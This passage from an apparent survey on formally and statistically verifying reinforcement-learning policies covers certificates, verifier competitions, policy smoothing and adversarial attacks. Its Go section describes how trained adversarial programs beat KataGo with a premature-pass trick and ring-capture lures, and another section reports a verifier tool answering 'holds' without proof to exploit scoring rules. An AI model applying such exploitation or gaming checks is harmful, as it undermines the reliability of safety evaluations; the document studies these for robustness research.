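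A verifier can cover whole runs by carrying the bounds forward from step to step. The next level of the tank is $s$ plus the inflow minus $y$. If the verifier treats the level and the outflow as unrelated, it computes a range of −4 to 4 for the level after one step. This range widens by 2 in each direction with every step and reaches −22 to 22 after ten, although the real level stays between −2 and 2. Better verifiers keep track of how the outflow depends on the level, but Marzari and colleagues report that these verifiers' bounds also get looser over longer runs.

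A *barrier certificate* needs to look only one step ahead. Let $f(s,\pi(s),w)$ be the next state when the policy $\pi$ acts in state $s$ and the environment picks a disturbance $w$ from a bounded set $W$. The certificate is a function $B$ with three properties:

- $B(s)\leq0$ in every starting state.
- $B(s)>0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(s)\leq0$, then $B(f(s,\pi(s),w))\leq0$ for every $w$ in $W$.

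The states with $B(s)\leq0$ are the continuous counterpart of the closed regions that certify endless safety games. A run starts in this set, and no disturbance can push it out.

For the tank, $B(s)=|s|-2$ works, and the proof uses the same two halves as before. In the upper half, $s-y=h_2-1$, which is between −1 and 0. In the lower half, $s-y=s-h_1$, which is at most 0, and at least $s/2-1\geq-2$ because $h_1\leq(s+2)/2$. Adding an inflow between 0 and 2 gives a next level between −2 and 2. This bound holds for every sequence of such inflows, including one chosen by an opponent who watches the tank. The bound fails if the inflow can reach 2.1, because a full tank then overflows even with the valve fully open.

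A barrier doesn't prove that the agent achieves anything. For that, control engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, which plays the part of a ranking function. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy that is lowest at the target and falls along every run. Under a constant disturbance the agent can rarely settle exactly at the target, so the goal becomes a target region $T$. The certificate is a function $V\geq0$ and a number $c>0$ such that, for every $w$ in $W$ and every state with $V(s)$ below some limit,

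$$V(f(s,\pi(s),w))\;\leq\;V(s)-c\quad\text{if } s \text{ is outside } T,$$

and every step from inside $T$ stays in $T$. A run from $s_0$ then reaches $T$ within about $V(s_0)/c$ steps and remains there.

The tank has no such function for a target region around $s=0$ that excludes a full tank. An inflow of 2 in every step keeps a full tank at level 2 forever, which is safe but never brings it back. If the inflow stays between 0.5 and 1.5, $V(s)=|s|$ falls by at least 0.5 per step whenever the level is more than 1 from the target. A full tank is then back within 1 of the target after at most two steps. (If the disturbance is random, the supermartingale rule takes the place of these conditions.)

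### One network proposes, a verifier objects

For realistic systems nobody can guess $B$ or $V$, so designers train a second neural network to represent it. Abate calls the result a *neural proof*. Training uses the same counterexample loop as the search for strategies in finite games. A learner fits the network to a sample of states, penalising every violation of the conditions. A verifier then searches the entire region for a state where a condition fails. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and fits the network again.

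Suppose the tank starts within 0.5 of the target and the inflow is again between 0 and 2. The loop might run as follows:

1. The learner proposes the levels from −0.5 to 0.5 as the region where $B\leq0$. The verifier returns $s=0$ with an inflow of 2, which leads to level 1.
2. The learner extends the region to −0.5 to 1. The verifier returns $s=0$ with an inflow of 0, which leads to −1.
3. The learner proposes −1 to 1. In this region $y=s+1$, so the next level is the inflow minus 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The verifier finds no counterexample.

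A network with two hidden units can represent the result, $B(s)=\max(0,s-1)+\max(0,-1-s)$, which is 0 inside the region and positive outside.

The learner, like any solver, does not need to be trusted. A loop that never succeeds does not show that the policy is unsafe, because the second network may be too small to represent a certificate. Some tools, including FOSSIL from Abate's group, train the policy and the certificate together. Others search for a certificate that shows only that every state has a suitable action, so the agent must solve an optimisation problem at each step to find one.

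Marzari and colleagues caution that a learned certificate is itself a neural network, so someone still has to verify it over the whole state space.

### The model is part of the proof

The verifier can't check the third barrier condition without a formula for $f$. The benchmark *cersyve*, which Kaulen and colleagues included in the competition, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two certificate networks, one from initial training and one from further tuning. The developers merged each certificate with the policy, the constraints and the dynamics into a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. An ordinary verifier can then test over the whole bounded state space whether the certificate's region respects the constraints and whether any step leaves that region.

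In another benchmark, a controller has to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Even the dynamics are a small neural network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so a successful proof establishes stability only for the approximation.

In both cases, the theorem is about the policy together with a model. If the tank's valve delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded outflow, a full tank with an inflow of 2 rises to $2+2-1.8=2.2$ and overflows, even though the proof is correct. Designers can guard against this by including the valve's error in the set of disturbances. The environment class must then be narrower in other respects, and the tank's certificate holds only if the inflow never exceeds 1.8.

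### Results of VNN-COMP 2025

The 2025 competition compared seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, with at most six hours per benchmark. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum was 1,600. The last two columns of the table count wrong answers under two rules, explained below. The other columns use the first rule.

| Tool | Score | "Holds" answers accepted | Violations found | Wrong, exact rule | Wrong, tolerant rule |
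|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

Scores are relative to the best competitor, so a tool can score high without solving nearly everything. Still, there has been progress on an old benchmark of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

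The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. One benchmark in the competition's second track uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 30,000 times as many as the largest cersyve network. But the properties to be verified concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas a safety certificate has to hold in every state the system might enter. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that a new method, which discards parts of a region early, cut the time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half.

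The "holds" column needs some caution because tools supply no proof for these answers, although they must support a reported violation with an input that causes it. The organisers accept a "holds" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox takes advantage of this rule. It samples inputs, looks for violations, and answers "holds" if it is confident that there are none. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar approach *falsification*, a search for counterexamples that guarantees nothing when it finds none. Some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools, and Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs of "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

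The organisers used two rules for wrong answers because of a problem they had not seen in earlier years. Different hardware can round arithmetic differently, so some inputs violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers scored the results twice, first requiring an exact violation on the checking machine and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 382 more of SobolBox's "holds" answers counted as wrong, and three tools that rely on bounds each had at least a dozen more errors.

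The same difference can arise between the verifier and the processor inside a robot. The usual protection is a safety margin. For example, if the verifier proves that the outflow stays below 1.99 and the total rounding error is less than 0.01, the real outflow stays below 2. The tank's barrier certificate has no margin, since a full tank with the greatest inflow stays at exactly 2, so the slightest upward error would invalidate the proof.

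### Certificates from a learned model

Often nobody has a formula for the environment. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, present CAROL, which learns a model of the environment while training the policy by trial and error. The opponent in CAROL distorts the agent's observations within fixed limits, and the certificate is a lower bound on the total reward.

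Their example has two steps. The state starts at 1, and the agent's action equals the state it observes. The reward at each step is the sum of the state and the action, and the next state is that sum plus random noise that averages to zero. Without interference, the expected total reward is 6. If the opponent can shift each observation by up to 0.5, then, ignoring the noise, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the second state between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3. The total reward therefore lies between 4 and 8, and the list of intervals is the certificate that the policy's expected reward is at least 4.

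The interval bound is exact in this example, because an opponent who always subtracts 0.5 brings the total down to exactly 4. The intervals were much looser in the tank example, because they ignored that a higher level also increases the outflow, which partly cancels the rise. CAROL includes the certified bound in its training objective, so it favours policies for which the intervals stay tight.

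The learned model may be wrong, and the theorem has to allow for this. Let $\hat R$ be the average certified reward over $N$ simulated runs of $T$ steps, with $R^{\#}$ for the certified reward of a single run. Let $\delta_E$ be the probability that the model's error in one step exceeds its stated limit. Assuming normally distributed noise, the true reward $R$ under the worst opponent satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

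$$R\;\geq\;\hat R-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[R^{\#}]}{N}}-\bigl(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\bigr)\,C,$$

where $C$ depends on the length of the run. More simulations shrink the second term but not the third. If $\delta_E$ is 0.1 per cent, the factor in front of $C$ is about 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000, so a model that is good enough for short runs may give a useless bound for long ones.

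Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots that hop, walk or run. Its policies had much higher certified rewards than policies from two earlier robust training methods, and performed about as well as them under actual attacks.

### Statistical verification

A designer can also bound the share of failures instead of covering every case. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) do this in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* for a pole-balancing cart with four state variables and a quadrotor with twelve. They begin with a region of starting states that a classical method certifies for a simple linear controller. They train a neural policy on this region and test it on randomly drawn starting states and disturbances. If the policy passes, they enlarge the region along one axis and repeat.

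A policy passes if it succeeds in every case drawn, and if there are enough cases to show with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of all cases break a constraint or miss the promised performance. In the simplest version of the test, 459 successes in a row are enough, by the same calculation as for sampled environments. The method's main advantage over branch-and-bound is that this number doesn't depend on how many state variables there are or how large the network is.

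The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the classically certified ones for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If both figures refer to volume, the axes of the region grew by about 57 per cent on average in each case, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because volume multiplies across more dimensions. Four policies from standard reinforcement learning all failed the test, even on the original regions. They broke constraints in 3 to 14 per cent of cases with the cart and in 5 to 48 per cent with the quadrotor.

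This guarantee is weaker than the one a barrier certificate gives, in two ways. An opponent who can choose the starting state or the disturbance can make the policy fail by picking any case from the failing 1 per cent. The 1 per cent risk that a bad policy passes by luck also applies to each test, so the overall risk grows if designers test many candidates until one passes.

The experiments also show how much the guarantees depend on the model. Policies that had passed the test only on the quadrotor's original region failed to complete a flight in a more detailed simulator. On the real quadrotor, with a powerful fan blowing at it, the linear controller also failed. Its mathematical proof covered only a linear approximation of the dynamics. The neural policies from the enlarged region had only statistical guarantees, but they completed the course.

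### A fallback policy with a guarantee

The network can also remain unverified if a trustworthy policy can take over from it. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, assume that the designer already has a slow or wasteful *fallback policy* that provably reaches the goal and stays there. Their program, CALF-Wrapper, decides at each step whether the network or the fallback acts.

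The decision uses a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward and is usually trained alongside the main network. The wrapper lets the main network act when the critic's estimate exceeds its previous best by at least a fixed amount $\nu$. Otherwise, it chooses at random between the main network and the fallback, and the probability of choosing the main network shrinks over time.

Suppose the estimate starts at −100, the wrapper caps it at 0, and $\nu=1$. The estimate can then set at most 100 new records. If the random chance at step $t$ is $0.99^t$, the network gets at most 100 further actions on average. So the network almost surely acts only finitely often, and the fallback takes over permanently after the network's last action. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback reaches the goal with at least a certain probability from every state, so does the combination.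 The proof requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit, but they don't have to be accurate.

The theorem requires a fallback that works from every state, so it does not apply if the network can crash the drone, since no fallback can then fly it home. The wrapper also doesn't prevent the agent from breaking constraints on its way to the goal. Shields and the older *Simplex* architecture address that problem. A Simplex system switches to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety, so the monitor must detect the danger early enough.

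Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper with networks of low, medium and high quality on four simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone. With suitable settings, the wrapped policies performed well and reached the goal in every observed run. The basic theorem guarantees less, because it doesn't limit how long reaching the goal can take. To bound the time, the designer has to know how quickly the fallback approaches the goal on average.

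## What changes when the environment adapts to the agent

An *oblivious* environment fixes all its responses before the run begins. An *adaptive* one chooses each response after seeing the run so far, as an opponent in a board game does. Developers usually test against oblivious environments because a list of responses is easy to generate in advance. Whether the results carry over to an adaptive environment depends on the policy and on the kind of guarantee.

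### When adapting makes no difference

If a proof covers a deterministic policy against every sequence of responses, it also covers environments that adapt to the agent. Suppose an adaptive environment produces the responses 0, 1, 1, and compare it with an oblivious environment that fixed the same list in advance. The policy's first action is the same in both cases because no response has arrived yet. The first response is also the same, so the second action is the same, and this continues to the end of the run. The two runs are therefore identical, and the proof already covers the oblivious one.

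This *replay argument* lets a checker for finite games substitute the policy into the formula and treat all the opponent's moves as "for all" variables, even though the opponent and the agent take turns. Supermartingale certificates don't need the argument because their conditions already let nature choose its probabilities again at every step. In other cases, the argument can fail if the policy uses chance or if the proof covers only some sequences of responses.

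### Policies that use chance

In a guessing game, the agent and the environment each choose heads or tails in every round, and the agent wins if the choices match. An agent that flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any fixed list of environment choices. It does equally well against an environment that sees all the earlier flips, because they contain no information about the next one. But if the environment sees the current flip before choosing, it can always pick the opposite side, and the agent never wins. The replay argument fails here because the environment's list depends on the flips, and the average of one half is guaranteed only for a list chosen independently of them.

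Reusing earlier flips can also make the agent predictable. Suppose it flips once and plays the result in all ten rounds. Against any fixed list, it still wins five rounds on average. An adaptive opponent learns the result in the first round and wins the other nine, so the agent averages half a win. Tests with fixed lists would give this policy the same average score as one that flips every round. Software that generates its "random" numbers from a guessable starting value has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows that value can compute every flip in advance.

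In a *concurrent* game, both sides move at the same time. Deterministic policies are enough for turn-based safety and reachability games, but *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) notes that concurrent games require randomisation even when the moves fully determine the next position. Suppose the agent in the guessing game reaches its goal with its first correct guess. If its policy is deterministic, an opponent who knows the policy can prevent a correct guess forever. If the agent flips a fair coin for each guess, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of preventing a correct guess for ten rounds and zero chance of preventing one forever.

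*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) calls a win *almost sure* if it has probability 1, and *limit-sure* if the agent can make its probability as close to 1 as it likes, whether or not it can reach 1. For example, a runner wants to cross a yard to get home, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. The runner loses by running when the opponent throws, and gets home by running when the opponent waits or by hiding when the opponent throws, since that uses up the snowball.

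A runner who runs with probability 1 per cent in each round gets home with probability at least 99 per cent, because a throw in any round hits with probability 1 per cent. An opponent who never throws only delays the runner, by 100 rounds on average. Running less often improves the guarantee but lengthens the wait. No policy guarantees 100 per cent, because the opponent can throw in the first round in which the runner might run, and a runner who never runs may never get home. According to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012), the agent in any concurrent reachability game can come within any chosen tolerance of the best possible value, but there may be no policy that attains it.

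Certifying a randomised policy requires no new method. Once the policy's probabilities are fixed, only the opponent still has choices, so the certificates for environments with chance apply. For the runner, a supermartingale can assign 0.01 to the yard, 1 to a hit and 0 to home. The expected next value is 0.01 if the opponent throws and 0.0099 if the opponent waits, so the certificate passes and bounds the risk of a hit at 1 per cent. A ranking function must also show that the runner doesn't stay in the yard forever. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) points out, however, that the best policy in a concurrent safety game may need irrational probabilities. In that case, a checker that works with exact fractions can only certify a policy slightly below the best.

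### Environments that switch

The plan of trying both doors to find a key fails if the environment can move the key between attempts. Likewise, a self-driving car might brake gently once to test for ice, find the road dry, and then drive fast. This is unsafe if the road can freeze later. The replay argument doesn't apply here, because the proof covered only roads that stay the same.

Agents that keep learning during deployment face the same problem in a more general form. Guarantees for them usually limit their *regret*, which compares the agent's total loss with that of the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that the usual definition is misleading when the opponent adapts. It calculates the loss from another action as if the opponent's responses would have stayed the same, but an adaptive opponent would have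 responded differently. For example, suppose one action makes the opponent assign the maximum loss to every action in the next round. An algorithm that repeats this action forever has close to the maximum possible loss, but its regret stays near zero because every alternative looks just as bad.

Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by playing another action from the start, including the opponent's reactions to that action. With $X_t$ for the agent's action in round $t$ and $f_t$ for the loss, which may depend on all actions so far, it is

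$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\Bigr]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

Against an oblivious environment, where the loss depends only on the current action, the two definitions agree.

No algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Suppose an algorithm starts with action A half the time. The opponent assigns no loss in the first round, then a loss of 1 in each later round if the first action was A and no loss otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds the algorithm loses about 500 on average, while always playing B would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss within each round. Learning can't reduce the loss, because it depends only on the first action.

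An opponent can also run a copy of the learning algorithm and set each action's loss to the probability that the algorithm is about to choose it. Arora and colleagues report that EXP3, a popular algorithm, then keeps incurring loss at a constant rate, although sticking to any one action would have led to far less loss.

Better guarantees are possible if the opponent remembers only the agent's last $m$ actions. The agent then repeats each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and learns only from the block's average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent responds as if the agent had always played the current action. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

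$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For a million rounds, with $m=1$, $R(J)=\sqrt{J}$ and blocks of 100, this is 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The original algorithm's ordinary regret would be only 1,000. Repeating actions in blocks is close to optimal, since *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) proves that policy regret must grow about as fast as $T^{2/3}$ even if the opponent remembers a single action and the agent sees the loss every action would have incurred.

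Low policy regret is still a weaker guarantee than a certificate, because it compares the agent only with the best single action, which may itself be bad. A winning strategy meets its specification, and the proof that it does so accounts for the opponent's reactions.

### What random tests leave open

If a policy passes 1,000 random tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most about 0.3 per cent of random cases. This bound doesn't apply when an opponent chooses the cases. Suppose a game has 20 rounds, the environment gives a true/false response in each, and a deterministic policy loses against exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of responses. A thousand random tests have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that sequence. An opponent who knows it wins every game, because the same responses always lead to the same run.

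Finding the sequence may also take far fewer than a million trials. If each correct response visibly weakens the agent's position, the opponent can try both responses in each round and keep the better one, which takes at most 40 trials. Anyone with a copy of the policy can do this before the real game starts.

### Policy smoothing

Random tests can support a guarantee against an opponent if the agent itself supplies the right kind of randomness. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an opponent who alters what the agent observes, for example the pixels of a video-game image. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the list of changes at step $t$, the opponent must stay within a budget $B$ for the whole run:

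$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\varepsilon_t\rVert^2}\;\leq\;B.$$

With $B=1$, the opponent can make one change of length 1 or a hundred changes of length 0.1. It chooses each change after seeing the states, observations and actions so far, so it can save its budget for critical moments. The game itself works as usual.

The defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the observation before the policy uses it. The opponent may know all the earlier noise but not the current step's noise, like the opponent who sees only past coin flips.

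Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers in 2019. A classifier looks at one image, and the noise spreads its possible inputs into a round cloud around that image. An attack shifts the cloud by at most $B$ without changing its shape, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how much the classifier's answers can change. This proof fails over several steps. Suppose the agent observes one number in each of two steps. The opponent may be able to tell from the agent's first action whether the first noise value was positive. It can then shift the second observation up if that value was positive and down otherwise. Half the cloud moves up and half moves down, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

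Kumar and colleagues solve this with an adaptive version of the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a classical result in statistics. Among all events with a given probability $p$ in the absence of an attack, the classical lemma identifies the one that a particular attack makes least likely. It consists of the outcomes whose probability the attack reduces most in proportion. The adaptive proof then simplifies the attack in four steps, none of which makes the worst case any better for the agent:

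1. If the opponent uses chance, some fixed choice is at least as harmful as the average, so the opponent can be deterministic.
2. The opponent spends whatever is left of its budget in the final step.
3. Given everything that happened before the last two changes, their combined length is fixed. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only this length matters, and the opponent can make the whole change in the earlier of the two steps.
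4. Repeating the third step moves the entire budget to the first number of the first observation.

The opponent now has nothing to react to, and only two clouds at a distance $B$ remain. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ without an attack, then under any attack within the budget

$$\Pr(\text{success})\;\geq\;\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Some values are:

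| Success without attack | $B/\sigma=0.5$ | $B/\sigma=1$ | $B/\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

If a smoothed agent succeeds in all of 1,000 random runs, the last row applies to it with 95 per cent confidence. Its chance of success is then at least 96 per cent against every opponent with a budget of $\sigma$. The same tests of an ordinary policy would give no guarantee against such an opponent.

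The formula is the same as for a single image, so the opponent's ability to adapt doesn't weaken the guarantee. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the game, because in some games an attack reaches it exactly. Kumar and colleagues give a one-step example in which the agent earns its reward only if the first number in the noisy observation is below a threshold.

They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the Atari games Pong and Freeway, where each observation is an image of 84 by 84 pixels. The Atari games are otherwise deterministic, so they had to add some randomness to the agent's actions. Without it, an agent could have memorised a winning list of actions and ignored its observations, and attacks on those observations would have had no effect. To estimate success without an attack, they ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes.

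They also attacked the unprotected agents with a program that saved its budget for the steps where a wrong action would be most damaging. In pole balancing and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the unprotected agents did worse under this attack than the smoothed agents are guaranteed to do under any attack. A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the bound allows. Either the bound is too cautious for these games or the attack was weak, and the experiments don't show which.

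In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. Disturbing 25 points as strongly as one takes five times the budget, because the squared lengths of the disturbances add up. Keeping $B/\sigma$ the same would require five times as much noise, which the agent can't tolerate. The theorem also has to cover games in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, whereas the points in Pong are almost independent.

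### Certifying each action

Another approach is to prove that the opponent can't change any of the agent's actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use an agent that estimates the value of each action, averages the estimates over many noisy copies of the observation, and takes the action with the highest average. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1 and the two highest averages are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the action stays the same for every change up to the length

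$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr).$$

For averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this *certified radius* is about $0.29\,\sigma$. More noise means a larger $\sigma$ but tends to bring the averages closer together, so the radius is largest at an intermediate amount of noise.

If the opponent stays within the radius at every step and the environment is deterministic, the run is the same as without an attack, so adapting doesn't help the opponent. But if the radius is too small at even one step, the opponent may change the action there, and the guarantee for the rest of the run is lost. This is a problem in games like Pong, where the agent's action hardly matters while the ball is moving away. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rises and falls periodically. Policy smoothing bounds the result of the whole episode, so it doesn't require every action to stay the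 same.

Which method gives the better guarantee depends on the attack. An opponent who can make a change of length 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a total $\ell_2$ budget of 1. A certified radius of 0.1 at every step rules out any effect from this attack, while policy smoothing with $\sigma=1$ guarantees a success probability of only 0.61 if the probability without an attack is 0.9. An opponent who can use the whole budget in one step can exceed the certified radius, but the policy-smoothing bound stays at 0.61.

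Wu and colleagues also bound the total reward by adding noise throughout a run. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this method works only against non-adaptive opponents. It bounds the total reward against adaptive opponents by solving an optimisation problem, whereas Kumar and colleagues must apply their formula separately to many reward thresholds. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on the adaptive lemma and trains policies to have a larger certified radius.

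### Go programs without certificates

Policy smoothing deals with an opponent who distorts observations. In Go, the opponent makes its own moves, and the game has about $10^{172}$ positions, far too many for the methods that solved checkers. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had no certificate, but it played far above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested KataGo against opponents trained to beat it.

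The researchers trained their programs in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs could make only legal moves, but they could run KataGo's neural network on any position while planning. The first program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then gave KataGo a rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result. Like a shield, this rule prevents the mistake whichever move the network selects, and the first program lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

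The second program found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which is well above the level of the best human players. With ten million search steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games. (This figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 84 per cent.)

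The program that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from the program's play and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. Wang and colleagues' program then won none of 50 games against a newer version of KataGo that used 32 search steps per move. After further training against the new versions, their program won 47 per cent of 400 games, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

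Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacking program took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team trained new attackers against each defence:

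| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of mutual training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of mutual training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91 per cent win rate used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. All the others used variants of the ring. Training the attackers took fairly little computing power. The one that won 81 per cent of games used less than 5 per cent as much as the defence it beat, and the one that won 42 per cent used 26 per cent as much.

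The defences made attacks harder. The attacker's 81 per cent win rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar decline for another attacker, which won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 search steps and 27 per cent at 65,536.

The nine rounds of mutual training resemble counterexample-guided search, but they did not end with a proof that no counterexample remained. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers from earlier rounds in most games when it used some search, but the last version still lost to new attackers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took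 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

Finding failures with less computation could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an opponent before searching for situations where a policy does badly. MADRID is still a form of testing, so it can't replace a proof.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers look for its weaknesses. Attackers have unlimited time to practise against a fixed program. However, a certificate for a program that keeps learning would apply only to the version that the checker examined, so every update would need a new check.

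## Which environments "every environment" can include

KataGo's attackers could make only legal moves, so "every response" had a precise meaning in their games. Outside board games, no given set of rules limits how the environment can respond, and no policy can succeed in literally every environment if the agent has to bring about its goal. For example, a robot that must carry a cup to a table will fail under any policy if its motors don't respond.

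Some requirements hold in every environment, but they concern only the agent's own actions. The bus arbiter, for example, can always keep its grants from overlapping because it controls them. Any guarantee about the world needs an environment class, and someone has to justify the choice of class.

### Impossible tasks and irreversible mistakes

A designer who can't describe the right class might let a program search for the hardest environments and train the agent on those. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, describes what happens with mazes. A program that tries to minimise the agent's reward builds mazes with no path to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. Dennis's remedy is to look at regret, here the gap between the agent's reward and what a better policy would have earned in the same maze. Take two plans and three mazes:

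| Maze | Reward of plan A | Reward of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 6 |
| Winding | 2 | 5 |
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 |

Both plans have a worst-case reward of 0, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Compared with the better plan in each maze, A falls short by at most 3 and B by at most 4, so A has the smaller worst-case regret. The impossible maze doesn't affect the choice when plans are compared by regret. Dennis's method, PAIRED, trains a second agent in the same mazes, estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' scores, and rewards the maze builder for that difference. On the hardest test mazes, PAIRED's agents did better than agents trained on random or worst-case mazes.

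Regret doesn't help with *traps*, which are states whose damage the agent can never make up for. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In one, action $a$ earns 1 point per round, while action $b$ leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to pick a first action, which either traps it or shows it which action is safe. If it picks $a$ with probability $q$, then over 1,000 rounds it loses $1000(1-q)$ points on average where $b$ is the trap, and $1000q$ where $a$ is. One of these losses is at least 500, whatever $q$ is.

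*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and lists the assumptions researchers use to avoid it. Most assume the agent can recover from any error, for example because it returns to its starting state after each attempt. Some judge the agent only against the best it could still do from the states it reached, so an agent that immediately falls into a trap counts as optimal from then on. Others give the agent a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions in advance. Kosoy warns that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments usually explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

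### Asking a mentor

The agent can also learn about traps from an advisor while it is running. In Kosoy's method, the agent may let the advisor choose any move. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Such an action must be safe because the advisor avoids traps.

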